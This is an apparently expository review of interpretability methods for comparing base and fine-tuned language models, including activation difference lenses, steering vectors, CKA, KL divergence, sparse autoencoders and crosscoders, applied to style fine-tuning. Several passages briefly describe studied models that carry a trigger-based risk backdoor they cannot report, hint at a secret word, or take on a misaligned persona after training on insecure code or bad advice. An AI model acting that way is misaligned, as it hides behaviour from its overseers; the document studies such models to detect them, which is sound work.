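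A difference that peaks in the top layers is not evidence that those layers learned the most. To isolate one layer's contribution, a researcher can feed the same input to the layer's original and fine-tuned versions, or turn on the adapter only at that layer.

### The Activation Difference Lens

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) shows how much a researcher can learn from these differences on text unrelated to the training data. Minder and colleagues ran 10,000 samples of ordinary text through both models, took the middle-layer hidden states for the first five tokens, and averaged the difference between the models at each position. They call this method the Activation Difference Lens (ADL).

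They decoded each average difference vector into words in two ways. The logit lens treats the vector as a final hidden state, multiplies it by the model's output matrix, and lists the highest-scoring tokens. Patchscope inserts the vector into a prompt that shows a pattern of repeated words and records which word the model produces next. They also steered the tuned model with a scaled-up copy of the vector while it answered 20 unrelated requests, such as one for a joke about a barista and a physicist.

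The team tested 33 fine-tuned models, none of them trained to imitate an author's style. They were built on seven chat models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty were trained on invented documents containing false facts, for example about baking cakes. Six were trained on bad medical, financial or sporting advice, which also makes a model misbehave more generally. Another six were trained to play a game in which they hint at a secret word, and one had developed a preference for cats from training on number sequences.

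At the best position, an average of 20% to 80% of the top 20 Patchscope tokens were relevant to the training data, depending on the kind of model. Steering produced text much closer to the training data than the models' normal answers. It made the cake model respond to unrelated requests with baking manuals.

The researchers then gave GPT-5 the decoded words and steered answers and asked it to work out what each model had been trained on. With these clues and five questions to the models, GPT-5 identified the broad aim of the training for 91% of the models. Without the clues, it did so for 39%, even with 50 questions. It correctly described the training in detail for 30% of the models with the clues and 1% without them. An AI grader assigned the scores, but GPT-5 also did better with the clues when other graders scored it.

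The vectors seem to capture subject and format better than details. In a reply under the team's earlier post of the same title (2025), one of the researchers reports that steering the original model with the cake vector made it write scientific-sounding documents about baking, but without the false facts. This is encouraging for a study of style because the average difference does contain something of the training text's manner, but it is mixed with the subject.

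In *Diff Mining*, Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) separated the two in a similar model using only its outputs. They recorded which tokens' scores fine-tuning had raised most on unrelated text, then grouped the tokens that tended to rise together. One group contained baking words, and another consisted almost entirely of fragments in capitals, which matched the headings in the training documents.

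### Learned skill or narrow overfitting

Minder and colleagues suspect that the trace is a form of overfitting. If every training document is about cake, a model can lower its loss by representing cake all the time, whatever the text. To test this, they removed the average difference δ̄ from the tuned model's states and put the base model's value in its place:

h̃ = P h^base + (I − P) h^tuned, where P = δ̄δ̄ᵀ/‖δ̄‖².

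P keeps only the part of a state that lies along δ̄. With this replacement, the models predicted their training documents less well. Two of the three models predicted ordinary text better, as the overfitting explanation implies. The third, Gemma 3 1B, predicted ordinary text slightly worse, but replacing its states along unrelated directions worsened its predictions about as much.

Mixing other text into the training data weakened the trace. The team kept 40,000 documents about a false fact and added up to 80,000 samples of ordinary text. Adding one ordinary sample for every ten documents weakened the trace substantially, and with equal amounts GPT-5 could no longer identify the broad aim on average. Llama 3.2 1B's belief in the false facts weakened too. The belief weakened much less in the other two models, so much of the trace was not needed for what they learned.

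But mixing didn't remove all evidence of the training subject. Kocher and colleagues found more relevant tokens than ADL did at every mixture they tried, including two parts ordinary text to one part training documents. Averaging activations over five positions at one layer evidently misses evidence that is still detectable in the output.

An author's collected works are also narrow training data, though less narrow than thousands of documents about one cake recipe. Minder and colleagues report that broad chat training left little or no trace, while training on a somewhat varied specialist domain left a partial trace. A style adapter probably falls somewhere in between.

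For style, the replacement test can't distinguish skill from overfitting. A constant push toward Melville would help a model predict Melville and hurt its predictions of other writers, whether the push encodes his subjects, such as whales, or his style, such as his use of semicolons. A more informative test would be to train several adapters on Melville mixed with increasing amounts of other writing, with a tag marking his passages. If the trace on untagged text fades as other writing is added, but the tagged output sounds just as much like Melville, then the trace wasn't what enabled the model to imitate him.

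Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) found in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* that ADL also easily misses a hidden behaviour if training penalises signs of it on ordinary text. ADL could miss a style tied to a tag in the same way.

### Adapters that act almost like a fixed vector

If the average difference captures so much, perhaps an adapter does little more than add a vector. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, examined this in Gemma 3 12B. Their tasks required a model to draw conclusions that its training examples only implied:

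- **Risky or safe behaviour.** The model learned to choose consistently risky (or safe) options, and then had to describe its own attitude to risk.
- **Locations.** It learned distances and directions from an unnamed "City 12345" to other cities, and had to identify the city.
- **Functions.** It learned inputs and outputs of a function with a meaningless name, such as f(x) = 3x + 2, and had to describe the function.
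- **Risk backdoor.** It learned to choose riskily only when a trigger was present, and had to report that it had such a trigger.

They trained rank-64 adapters on MLP blocks only, either in all layers or in one. On the first three tasks, an adapter in the best single layer did at least as well as adapters in all layers. They then collected the vectors that the single-layer adapter added at 20 tokens of a training example and 20 tokens of a passage about the battle of Trafalgar, and computed the cosine similarity of every pair. Nearly all the cosines had an absolute value close to 1, so the adapter was adding vectors along a single line, even on text unrelated to its training. The paper leaves the backdoor task out of this comparison.

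Absolute cosine ignores length and sign. The vectors (5, 0) and (−1, 0) have an absolute cosine of 1, though one is five times as long and points the other way. A rank-1 adapter would always give an absolute cosine of 1, because b(aᵀz) lies along b whatever z is. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026), a study of image models, notes that such an adapter is a steering vector whose weight depends on the input. At rank 64, though, this result was not guaranteed.

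Replacing the adapter with a constant vector is a stronger test. On the functions task, vectors extracted from the adapter by averaging reproduced the behaviour in early layers, but less reliably than the adapter. Vectors the researchers trained from scratch matched or outperformed adapters on all three tasks. For locations and functions, they added the constant vector only at the code name.

The backdoor task was the exception. Both adapters and trained vectors learned when to take risks on new examples of the same kind, but neither enabled the model to report its backdoor. The success on new examples is still surprising, because adding the same vector at the last token of every prompt produced behaviour that depended on a trigger. The vector probably changes the last token's attention query so that it matches something in the prompt only when the trigger is present. A constant vector could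 similarly make a model put semicolons in the right places, if the base model already distinguishes those places.

### How much of the difference is shared

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models*, tested the idea on a much larger scale, with 18 language models. They trained rank-8 adapters for 17 question-answering and classification tasks and nine behaviours, such as answering in a given language, persona or format. They split each activation difference into its average over texts and a remainder, δ(x) = δ̄ + δ̃(x). Because the remainders average to zero,

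mean ‖δ(x)‖² = ‖δ̄‖² + mean ‖δ̃(x)‖².

Suppose the activation differences between the two models are (3, 1) on one text and (3, −1) on another. The average difference is (3, 0), which has a squared length of 9. The mean squared length of the two differences is 10, so the average accounts for 90% of it.

The average difference accounted for 83% of the squared difference in hidden states on the tasks and 71% on the behaviours. For the adapters' own outputs, measured matrix by matrix, the share was 89% on both. It may be lower in the hidden states partly because the frozen layers process the same change differently for different texts. Full fine-tuning gave 81% on the tasks, so the pattern isn't specific to LoRA.

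High figures of this kind are less impressive than they look. An adapter with random weights also moved the hidden states in a consistent direction, with an average cosine to its own mean of 0.84 on the tasks, compared with 0.91 for trained adapters. The likely reason is that hidden states have a large average of their own, μ. For any update ΔW,

ΔWz = ΔWμ + ΔW(z − μ),

so when μ is large, even a meaningless update adds nearly the same vector to everything. Training shows up in where the vector points. Gröger and colleagues separately trained a "shift adapter", a single vector per layer, and its cosine with the trained LoRA's average was 0.64 on the tasks. With the random adapter's average it was 0.06.

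The shift adapter raised accuracy on the tasks from 62.0% to 74.6%, matching LoRA's 74.5% with about a two-hundredth of the parameters. Replacing a trained LoRA's output at each matrix with its average preserved 85% of LoRA's gain. Removing the average and keeping the rest still preserved 61%, so the average was nearly sufficient on these tasks but not necessary. For the behaviours most like style (language, persona and format), removing the average preserved only 33% of the gain.

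Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order Steering*, describe when a vector should be a good substitute. Multiply an adapter by a dial s, from 0 (the base model) to 1 (the tuned model). For small s,

h(x, s) ≈ h(x, 0) + s·g(x),

where g(x) is the rate at which the state starts to move as s increases. A fixed vector replaces g(x) with its average over texts. The substitution fails if the path bends sharply between 0 and 1, or if g(x) varies a lot from text to text.

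### What a test on style would need

None of these studies trained a model on an individual author. The closest evidence comes from Gröger and colleagues, who found constant vectors that made 14 models write in the style of particular eras and registers. The models could presumably already write in those styles when asked. A famous author's style may be similar, but an unpublished author's may be more like the team's two arbitrary codes, which a model could learn only from the training data. Reducing LoRA to its average kept 74% of the gain on these codes, the lowest figure for any group, although a vector trained directly on a code did as well as LoRA.

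To show that the finding extends to style, a researcher would have to replace a style adapter with its average output and have the model write long passages on subjects missing from the training data. The style score would need to stay close to the full adapter's, without more copying. The passages need to be long because Gröger and colleagues' adapters worked mainly while the model read the prompt. Adapters switched on only for the prompt kept 83% of their gain, and those switched on only for the answer kept 12%. Those results came from answers to test questions, whereas a model writing a page of prose reads nearly all its text from its own output.

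The vector would also have to be specific to the author. If Melville's vector improves imitations of Austen just as much, it encodes something like "old novel", much as StyleVector's directions may encode little more than "not written by GPT-3.5". Several training runs per author are essential, because Wang, Engels and colleagues found that vectors trained for the same function from different random seeds had low cosine similarity. Two authors' vectors could therefore point in different directions only because their seeds differed.

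If the replacement fails, the cause may be the particular vector used. Gröger and colleagues found that their trained shifts produced the intended behaviour 68% of the time, compared with 17% for the best of three kinds of vector extracted from activations. A failed attempt to steer with an average difference is therefore weak evidence that a style needs more than a constant vector.

### Centred kernel alignment

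Researchers often compare two models with a single similarity score, and linear centred kernel alignment (CKA) is a common choice. Put the base model's states for n passages in the rows of a matrix X and the tuned model's in Y. Subtract each column's mean to get X_c and Y_c. Then

CKA(X, Y) = ‖Y_cᵀX_c‖² / (‖X_cᵀX_c‖ · ‖Y_cᵀY_c‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1, and is 1 if the passages are arranged in the same way in both models, apart from rotation and overall scale.

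Suppose fine-tuning adds the same vector v to every state. Each row of Y is then the corresponding row of X plus v. The column means also rise by v, so subtracting them gives Y_c = X_c, and

CKA = ‖X_cᵀX_c‖² / ‖X_cᵀX_c‖² = 1.

Suppose each state is a single number, and the states are 1, 2 and 3 in the base model and 4, 5 and 6 in the tuned model. Centring turns both sets into −1, 0 and 1, so CKA is 1. If the tuned states are instead 4, 5 and 9, centring turns them into −2, −1 and 3, and CKA falls to 25/28, or about 0.89.

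CKA therefore does not detect the component that made up most of the activation difference in Gröger and colleagues' experiments. A style adapter that only added one vector per layer could have a CKA close to 1 at every layer, and a researcher might conclude that it had changed almost nothing.

CKA can also miss a change in how the passages are arranged. For example, the states might have two uncorrelated coordinates, one for topic with a variance of 100 and one for style with a variance of 1. If fine-tuning replaces the style coordinate with random noise of the same variance, CKA falls only from 1 to 10,000/10,001. Small samples inflate the score, and with far fewer passages than dimensions, even unrelated sets of states can score close to 1. Shuffling the passages in one model, as Gröger and colleagues do with behaviours, shows how high the score would be by chance.

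### Divergence between the outputs

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the probabilities that the models give to the next token. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, average it over inputs:

KL = mean over x of Σ_y p_tuned(y | x) log [p_tuned(y | x) / p_base(y | x)].

KL divergence between the two models' next-token predictions can detect changes that CKA can't. Suppose adding the vector v to every final state raises the semicolon's score by 2 and leaves the other tokens' scores unchanged. Where the base model gave a semicolon a 5% probability, the tuned model gives it 28%. The KL divergence of the tuned model's prediction from the base model's at that position is about 0.28 nats, while CKA is exactly 1.

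KL divergence is less informative about what happens inside the models. Nielsen and colleagues prove that two models can have an arbitrarily small KL divergence even when no linear map turns one model's final states into the other's. Their construction rearranges the output vectors, which are the rows of the matrix that scores each token. *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (2026) concludes that a model trained to copy another's probabilities may still represent text very differently.

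The danger is smaller with a style adapter that leaves the output matrix frozen. If the two models give identical probabilities, then for every token y and a reference token 0, with output vectors u_y and u_0,

(h^tuned − h^base) · (u_y − u_0) = 0.

When the vectors u_y − u_0 span the whole space, only h^tuned = h^base satisfies this, so the final states must match. If the probabilities are only close, the final states can differ somewhat, especially in directions that affect only very unlikely tokens. Activations in earlier layers may differ a lot if later layers cancel the difference.

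Like the training loss, KL reflects both style and subject, and the subject can easily dominate. If tuning raises the probability of a semicolon from 5% to 30%, the divergence at that position is 0.32. If it raises the probability of "Ahab" from 0.1% to 50%, the divergence is 2.76, more than eight times as large. Because most tokens on a page are unaffected, a real change in punctuation may barely raise the page's average. Listing the tokens whose scores rose most, as Kocher and colleagues do, would show whether these were mainly names or punctuation.

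## New features or old features used differently

A list of the tokens whose scores rose shows what the tuned model writes more often, but not whether fine-tuning gave it a new way to represent text or made it use an old one more. To find out, researchers break the hidden states of the original and tuned models into smaller parts, called features, and check which ones the two models share.

### Sparse autoencoders

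A single coordinate of a hidden state rarely has a clear meaning. The usual explanation is that a model represents far more concepts than it has dimensions, so each concept gets a direction instead of a coordinate of its own. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that tries to recover those directions. For a hidden state h, it computes a strength f_i for each feature and adds up the features' directions d_i in those proportions:

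f = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc)
ĥ = Σ_i f_i d_i + b_dec

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, so most features are off at any one token. Training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ_i f_i ‖d_i‖.

The first term measures how badly the features reconstruct the state. The second, called the L1 penalty, increases the loss for every active feature, and λ scales this increase.

Suppose the dictionary holds three directions in two dimensions: (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The state (1.2, 1.6) equals 1.2 times the first plus 1.6 times the second, with a penalty of 2.8λ. It also equals 2 times the third, with a penalty of 2λ, so training favours the one-feature description. Researchers then guess what a feature means from the texts where it is strongest, or from the words the logit lens gives for its direction.

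### Crosscoders

Two autoencoders trained separately end up with separate dictionaries, and feature 17 in one has nothing to do with feature 17 in the other. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced the crosscoder, which can learn one dictionary for two models. At each token a feature has a single strength, computed from both models' hidden states, but it has one direction for the base model and another for the tuned model. The loss adds the two reconstruction errors and penalises both directions:

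‖h^base − ĥ^base‖² + ‖h^tuned − ĥ^tuned‖² + λ Σ_i f_i (‖d_i^base‖ + ‖d_i^tuned‖).

To classify a feature, researchers compare the lengths of its two directions:

R_i = ‖d_i^tuned‖ / (‖d_i^base‖ + ‖d_i^tuned‖).

A feature with R near 0.5 is shared by both models. If R is near 1, only the tuned model seems to use the feature, and if R is near 0, only the base model does. A shared feature can still have a different direction in each model. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues interpret this as the two models using the same feature differently.

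### Two hypotheses

Fine-tuning on an author's writing might create new features, such as a direction for that author's habit of ending paragraphs with a question. Or it might change the strength of features the base model already had, such as by strengthening those for formal syntax and weakening those for slang. If it creates features, a crosscoder trained on both models should find some that exist only in the tuned model, and removing them should make the imitation worse. If it changes strengths, most of the effect should come from features the two models share.

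There is good evidence that LoRA can amplify an existing direction. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026), LoRA training on insecure code moved the hidden states of Qwen2.5-32B about eight units along a direction for a misaligned persona, while training on secure code moved them less than half a unit. Full fine-tuning of the instruction-tuned model on either kind of code moved them slightly the other way. Results from full fine-tuning may therefore be a poor guide to what a LoRA style adapter does.

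The two hypotheses are also less distinct than they look. Suppose the base model has a feature (1, 0) for archaic words and another, (0, 1), for commands, and the two rarely occur together. After fine-tuning on Marcus Aurelius, they activate together, with strengths in a ratio of three to four. A dictionary trained on the tuned model can now lower its sparsity penalty by adding the direction (0.6, 0.8). This would look like a new feature for archaic commands, although only the strengths of the two old features have changed.

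### A small Llama tuned on the *Meditations*

Arshavir Blackwell and John Holman ran the experiments that come closest to answering the question for style. They fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B with LoRA on the *Meditations*, as Blackwell describes in *Inside a Fine-Tuned Language Model*, a lesson from an audio course. Their corpus combined archaic English translations with modern commentary on Marcus Aurelius, so they could compare two kinds of English about the same philosophy.

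Blackwell trained one autoencoder on the base model's activations and one on the tuned model's, then tested each on the other model's activations. Reconstruction error was 5.01 times as high with the swapped autoencoders as with the matched ones. It was higher on all 779 chunks of text, and the ratio was nearly the same across four random seeds. The ratio was 6.86 on archaic chunks and 4.35 on modern ones. Blackwell infers from the ratio on modern chunks that fine-tuning changed how the model represents philosophy as well as style.

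The ratio can't support that conclusion without a baseline. Two autoencoders trained on the same base model with different seeds would also reconstruct worse after a swap, and how much worse is unknown here. If only the decoders were swapped, as the lesson describes, the gap could be huge even between identical models, because the two autoencoders order their features differently. In a later newsletter, *The Pattern Holds*, Blackwell describes comparing whole autoencoders, which avoids that problem.

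The autoencoders also had very little training data. According to the newsletter, the dictionary had 6.5 features for every training vector, so a dictionary of 12,000 features was trained on about 1,850 vectors. A dictionary that size can store almost every training vector as a separate feature. It would then do much better on its own model's states than any other dictionary could, even if the two models were nearly the same.

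The modern text doesn't isolate philosophy either, because it was part of the training corpus and commentary has its own style, with stock phrases such as "A reader can learn from this that". Ordinary news text would have been a useful comparison, because a gap of around 4 there would mean that the 4.35 had little to do with Stoicism. The higher figure for archaic text fits a larger change for that register, though the register comes from the translators rather than Marcus.

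### Features with clear labels and little effect

Blackwell and Holman trained a crosscoder on both models to find out what had changed. At layer 22 of 28, 15 features fired almost exclusively on the tuned model. The clearest was feature 10347, which under the logit lens gave the first halves of contractions, such as "shouldn", "isn" and "wouldn". The translations use "do not" where modern English has "don't", so it looked like a feature for avoiding contractions.

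They then set each of the 15 features to zero in turn and measured how the model's predictions changed. Only two made a meaningful difference. Zeroing the contraction feature had almost no effect, even though it fired only in the tuned model and on the right text. The tuned model can therefore avoid writing "don't" without this feature.

A list of a style adapter's features may not explain how it produces the style. However, testing features by removing them one at a time can miss real causes. For example, if either of two features is enough to suppress contractions, removing only one changes nothing, while removing both would bring the contractions back. A more sensitive test would remove several related features together and measure the probability of a contraction wherever one could occur.

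A feature with a clear label can have a strong effect on the model's output or none. Blackwell concludes that the features that are easy to interpret aren't the ones that affect the output, but his own figures don't quite support that. *The Pattern Holds* reports that feature 1168 had the largest effect of any single feature at layer 22, and its label was equally clear, with words such as "freedom", "holiness" and "equanimity". A post by Anthropic's interpretability team on the Transformer Circuits Thread makes a similar point with ten groups of three to five similarly labelled features, where only one feature in each group steers the model's answer. The team chose the groups for that property, so they don't show how common the problem is.

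Layer 16 had six features specific to the tuned model. Three of them affected the output according to the audio lesson, but four did according to the newsletter. The newsletter's correction of 24 March 2026, for an error in the analysis pipeline, may explain the difference. The choice of threshold could also matter. The strongest feature at layer 16 had a peak effect of 0.207, and the newsletter describes 0.191 as close to the point where single features begin to show a real signal.

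### The case for shared features

Blackwell and Holman think most of the adaptation lies in the 271 features that both models use at layer 22. Their best evidence is that the reconstruction gap was still nearly five on the 78% of modern chunks that activated none of the 15 tuned-model features, so something other than those features must account for the gap there.

The tuned-model features explained about 35% of the variance in the gap, and Blackwell attributes the other 65% to changed strengths in the shared features. That doesn't follow, because the unexplained variance also includes the effects of noise, badly fitted dictionaries and changes that the crosscoder missed.

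The direct counts are more informative. Fine-tuning weakened most shared features, whatever kind of text they responded to:

| Shared features that fire mostly on | Share weakened by fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| Archaic text | 70% |
| Both kinds | 64% |
| Modern text | 82% |

Blackwell thinks the adapter weakens almost all features, and modern English ones most, so that what remains sounds archaic. A probe trained to look for added features would miss such a change. But if the tuned model's hidden states were slightly smaller in norm overall, most features would appear weaker for that reason alone. This would less easily explain the 12-point difference between modern and archaic features, though Blackwell gives no group sizes, so it's unclear how much of that difference is chance. It would also help to know whether strengthening the weakened modern features made the tuned model sound modern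 again.

*The Pattern Holds* tested shared features in groups, using k-means clustering to sort the 211 at layer 16 into five groups. Features in the same group tended to fire on the same chunks. The group with the largest effect had 81 features, which fired on passages about death and impermanence. Its peak effect was 1.449, seven times that of the best single feature. Blackwell takes this as evidence that the group is the right unit of analysis, but the effect averages only 0.018 per feature. A random group of 81 shared features might do as well, and he reports no such comparison here. The groups were also poorly separated, with a silhouette score of 0.098 out of a maximum of 1.

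### Twelve advertising styles in one adapter

The same newsletter reports a run on 1,200 synthetic advertisements in which one adapter learned 12 styles, from legal boilerplate to whimsical copy for children. On text outside the adapter's training data, the median gap was 6.4 at layer 16 and 7.7 at layer 22, where it ranged from 5.3 for Hollywood glamour to 15.2 for the children's copy.

For advertising, 81 features at layer 22 fired only in the tuned model, 254 only in the base model and 329 in both. Blackwell compares the 81 out of 664 (12.2%) with 15 out of 286 (5.2%) for the *Meditations* and suggests that twelve styles require more purpose-built features than one. But the 664 includes features found only in the base model, while the 286 (15 found only in the tuned model plus 271 shared) does not. Excluding them from the advertising total gives 81 out of 410, or 19.8%, so the contrast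 is larger than he reports, if the features are real.

Some of the 81 features were closely tied to a style. A group of eight fired on all 100 children's advertisements and on only 13 others. These eight may respond to subject matter rather than style, because the children's advertisements have their own subjects, such as toys and stars. Another group of 11 features reliably fired together but had a peak effect of only 0.008, so here too some of the most consistent features had almost no effect.

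The shared features grouped some of the twelve styles together. The largest group combined Southern hospitality, Americana, Hollywood, dad jokes and wellness, which Blackwell calls a warm, narrative register. Tech start-up manifestos were grouped with children's copy, perhaps because both use short declarative sentences. If these groupings hold up, an adapter trained on one author may mostly recombine registers that the base model already has. However, the evidence is thin, because the groups' silhouette score was 0.061 and their labels came from reading the texts afterwards.

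### A programmer's style

Kai's *A Developer Inside a Code Model* (2026), a post by a team that works on keeping code consistent, is a rare study of a model tuned on one programmer's code. The team trained a rank-32 adapter for Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B on 20 repositories. After the Rust code `pub use crate::`, the base model's top prediction was "error", at 3.9%, while the tuned model's was "config", at 26%. The new prediction matches the programmer's own projects, so it reflects a memorised name as much as a habit of style.

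A sparse autoencoder at layer 12 found 1,848 features whose firing rates had changed, and those that changed most had labels such as Django fields and version numbers. A second method, which splits weight matrices into small components, gave equally convincing labels for Rust and TypeScript conventions. It gave the same labels when applied to the base model with the same code as input, so the labels described the programming languages in the corpus. A "Stoic vocabulary" feature found by a crosscoder trained on Stoic text needs the same check against the base model.

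With the text held fixed, the number of active components at layer 12 rose from 14 to 42. Kai concludes that the adapter promoted circuits the model already had, but the increase could also mean that the adapter added components. No ablation supports this conclusion, and the decomposition was trained for 1,500 steps, compared with 400,000 in the original method. The post's control experiment is therefore more valuable than its conclusion.

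### Internal change against output change

Blackwell, in *The Internal–Output Decorrelation*, compares 12 fine-tuning runs: three sizes of Llama (3B, 8B and 70B), each tuned on the *Meditations*, Seneca's letters, advertising copy, and Alpaca, a set of instructions with answers. Every run used rank 16 and only 50 training steps. Internal change is the largest reconstruction gap, and output change is the KL divergence from the base model's predictions. These are the results at 70B:

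| Training text | Reconstruction gap | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising | 340.2 | 0.478 |
| Seneca | 99.5 | 1.24 |
| *Meditations* | 77.1 | 0.72 |
| Alpaca | 39.8 | 1.41 |

The advertising run has the largest internal change and the smallest output change, and Alpaca is the reverse. Blackwell reports a Spearman correlation of ρ = −0.80 and concludes that internal and output change "actively anti-correlate" in large models. Spearman's ρ compares rankings. With d for the difference between a corpus's two ranks and n for the number of corpora,

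ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1)).

Advertising ranks highest on one measure and lowest on the other, and Alpaca does the reverse, so each has a rank difference of 3. Seneca and the *Meditations* each have the same rank on both measures. The rank correlation is therefore 1 − 6 × 18/60 = −0.80.

Four corpora can be ranked in only 24 orders, and eight of these give a correlation of 0.80 or stronger in either direction. A result this strong would therefore occur by chance one time in three. The post's second correlation of −0.80, between how badly the base model predicts a text and how many new features the model gains, has the same weakness. Across all 12 runs, the correlation between internal and output change is +0.71, which Blackwell attributes to larger models scoring higher on both.

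The gap is also a ratio, the swapped autoencoder's error divided by the matched one's, so it can be large simply because the matched error is small. If the swapped error is 0.51, the gap is 5.1 when the matched error is 0.1 and 340 when it is 0.0015. Blackwell's descriptions of the output changes don't help, because he describes similar values differently. He calls a KL of 0.49 substantial for Seneca at 8B but says that advertising's 0.478 at 70B "barely moves".

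He now classes the *Meditations* and Seneca runs as building new features, and Alpaca as changing the strength of old ones. He had argued earlier that the 3B model's *Meditations* adapter worked mainly by changing the strength of old features. The larger model might behave differently, but a large gap can't show that, because in the 3B run, chunks that activated no new features still had a gap of nearly five.

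The Alpaca result has better support. When Blackwell and Holman moved the features the crosscoder identified back toward their base-model values, the 70B model's output also moved part of the way back. Random feature sets of the same size and noise of matched size had no such effect. The experiments with grouped features lacked this comparison, which would be worth repeating on the *Meditations*.

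### Chance levels for new directions

In *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters*, Prasanth K (2026) looked for new features in Gemma-2-9B after training adapters of rank 4 to 32 on Alpaca. He measured how the adapters changed the model's activations, and the paper wrongly equates these differences with the adapter's own output. At each of six layers, he trained a sparse autoencoder on the differences and compared its 16,384 directions with the 16,384 in Gemma Scope, a public set of autoencoders for the base model.

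The average cosine similarity between each new direction and its closest Gemma Scope direction was about 0.071. The paper puts the expected value for random vectors at about zero, and treats the low average as evidence that LoRA's features are geometrically separate from the base model's.

Zero is the expected cosine for one random pair, but each direction had 16,384 candidates, and he kept the best. In d dimensions the cosine between two random directions has a standard deviation of 1/√d. With d = 3,584, that is 0.0167. The best of n random cosines has a median of x standard deviations, where

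Φ(x)^n = 1/2.

For n = 16,384, x is about 3.93, so a feature's best match in an unrelated dictionary would typically have a cosine of 3.93 × 0.0167, or about 0.066. The medians in the paper range from 0.0655 to 0.0671, so a typical feature in the adapter's dictionary matches Gemma Scope about as well as a random vector would. The average of 0.071 is a little higher, at least partly because a few features have much closer matches.

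A match at chance level could still mean that the adapter uses a new direction. But a feature that never fired during training would also match at chance level, because it would have kept its random starting direction. On average, only 10 to 42 features were active per token, so there may be many features that never fired. Prasanth K acknowledges that the study did not compare two autoencoders trained on the same base model. That comparison would show how well two dictionaries match when the model has not changed.

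The second measure uses the principal angles between two subspaces, each spanned by the 256 main directions of one dictionary. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between any vector in one subspace and any vector in the other. The next is the smallest angle between vectors perpendicular to the first pair, and so on up to 256 angles. Their mean was 73.7°, 66.3% were above 70°, and none were below 20°. The paper presents this as rigorous confirmation of the separation.

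Two random 256-dimensional subspaces of a 3,584-dimensional space also have only large angles between them. The squared cosines of these angles average 256/3,584, or 1/14. The mean angle is about 77°, roughly 75% of the angles are above 70°, and the smallest is near 59°. The measured subspaces are therefore slightly closer together than random ones, but the absence of angles below 20° does not distinguish them from random subspaces.

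Gemma Scope also failed to reconstruct the activation differences, with an error larger than the differences at every layer and rank. But it was trained on whole hidden states rather than differences, and its decoder adds a fixed vector, b_dec, to every reconstruction. A fairer test would reconstruct the base and tuned states separately and then subtract, which would cancel b_dec. The adapters' answers to test prompts were also identical to the base model's, so there was little change in behaviour to explain.

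### How crosscoders produce false new features

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, give the strongest evidence so far for new features. They fully fine-tuned the same Qwen models on mathematics, once by supervised imitation of worked solutions, which is how style tuning works, and once by reinforcement learning. Most crosscoder features were shared in both cases, but supervised training also produced many features with R above 0.8, some close to 1, while reinforcement learning produced few.

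However, their crosscoder used the L1 penalty. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found that this penalty can make an old feature look new in two ways (*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*).

They call one of these complete shrinkage. Suppose a feature for archaic words contributes 0.1 to the base model's state and 1 to the tuned model's state, along the same direction. With a strength of 1, λ = 0.3, and b and t for the lengths of the base and tuned directions, training minimises

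(0.1 − b)² + (1 − t)² + 0.3(b + t).

The best t is 0.85. Any length above zero for b increases the penalty by more than it reduces the reconstruction error, so the best b is 0 and R is 1. The crosscoder therefore classifies the feature as new and belonging only to the tuned model, when it is an old feature that fine-tuning made ten times stronger.

The other is latent decoupling. A shared feature with two directions of length 1 adds 2λf to the penalty. The crosscoder could instead use one feature for the base model and another for the tuned model, each adding λf. The total is the same, so the penalty doesn't discourage the split. Minder and colleagues found such pairs, one "base-only" and one "chat-only", that pointed in exactly the same direction.

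Mishra-Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic found that features exclusive to one model fired about ten times as often as shared ones, often in unrelated contexts. They attribute this to competition for a limited number of features. A shared feature lowers the error for two models, so an exclusive one is learned only if it fires in more contexts. They also found nearly equal numbers of exclusive features in the two models, often for similar contexts. In a simulation, they reproduced this symmetry by giving both models the same features but making those features fire at different times in each. A feature that seems to have disappeared during fine-tuning and one that seems to have appeared may therefore be the same feature, used in slightly different contexts.

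If Blackwell and Holman used the original penalty, some of their tuned-model features may be artefacts of this kind. That might explain why most of them had no effect when removed.

### Remedies

Minder and colleagues devised a check called Latent Scaling. It takes a feature that the crosscoder assigns to the tuned model alone and finds the multiple β of it that best explains some part of the base model's activations:

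minimise over β: Σ_x ‖β f(x) d^tuned − y(x)‖².

They first set y to the base model's reconstruction error, which exposes complete shrinkage, and then to its reconstruction, which exposes decoupling. They divide each β by the corresponding value for the tuned model. If both ratios are low, the feature really is specific to the tuned model. When they compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, most of the 3,176 "chat-only" features found with the L1 penalty failed this test.

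Their alternative penalty, BatchTopK, keeps only the strongest features in each batch, an average of 100 per token, and sets the rest to zero. Since it doesn't penalise length, a weak base direction can remain, and a duplicated feature takes up two places instead of one. Most of the chat-only features found this way passed. To measure their effect, the team added them to the base model's activations and ran the result through the chat model's upper layers. Near the start of a response, adding the half with the highest R closed 50% of the gap to the real chat model, measured by KL divergence, and adding the other half closed 6%. With the L1 penalty, the features with the lowest R closed more of the gap than those with the highest.

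Mishra-Sharma and colleagues instead require about 10,000 of the dictionary's 250,000 features to have the same direction in both models. The penalty on these shared features is only 10% to 20% of the normal one, so they capture most of what the models have in common. The remaining exclusive features became less frequent and easier to interpret.

A style adapter poses a further difficulty, because its effects may be too small to earn a feature at all. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, address this by adding a loss for the activation difference Δ:

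‖Δ − (W_tuned − W_base) z_Δ‖².

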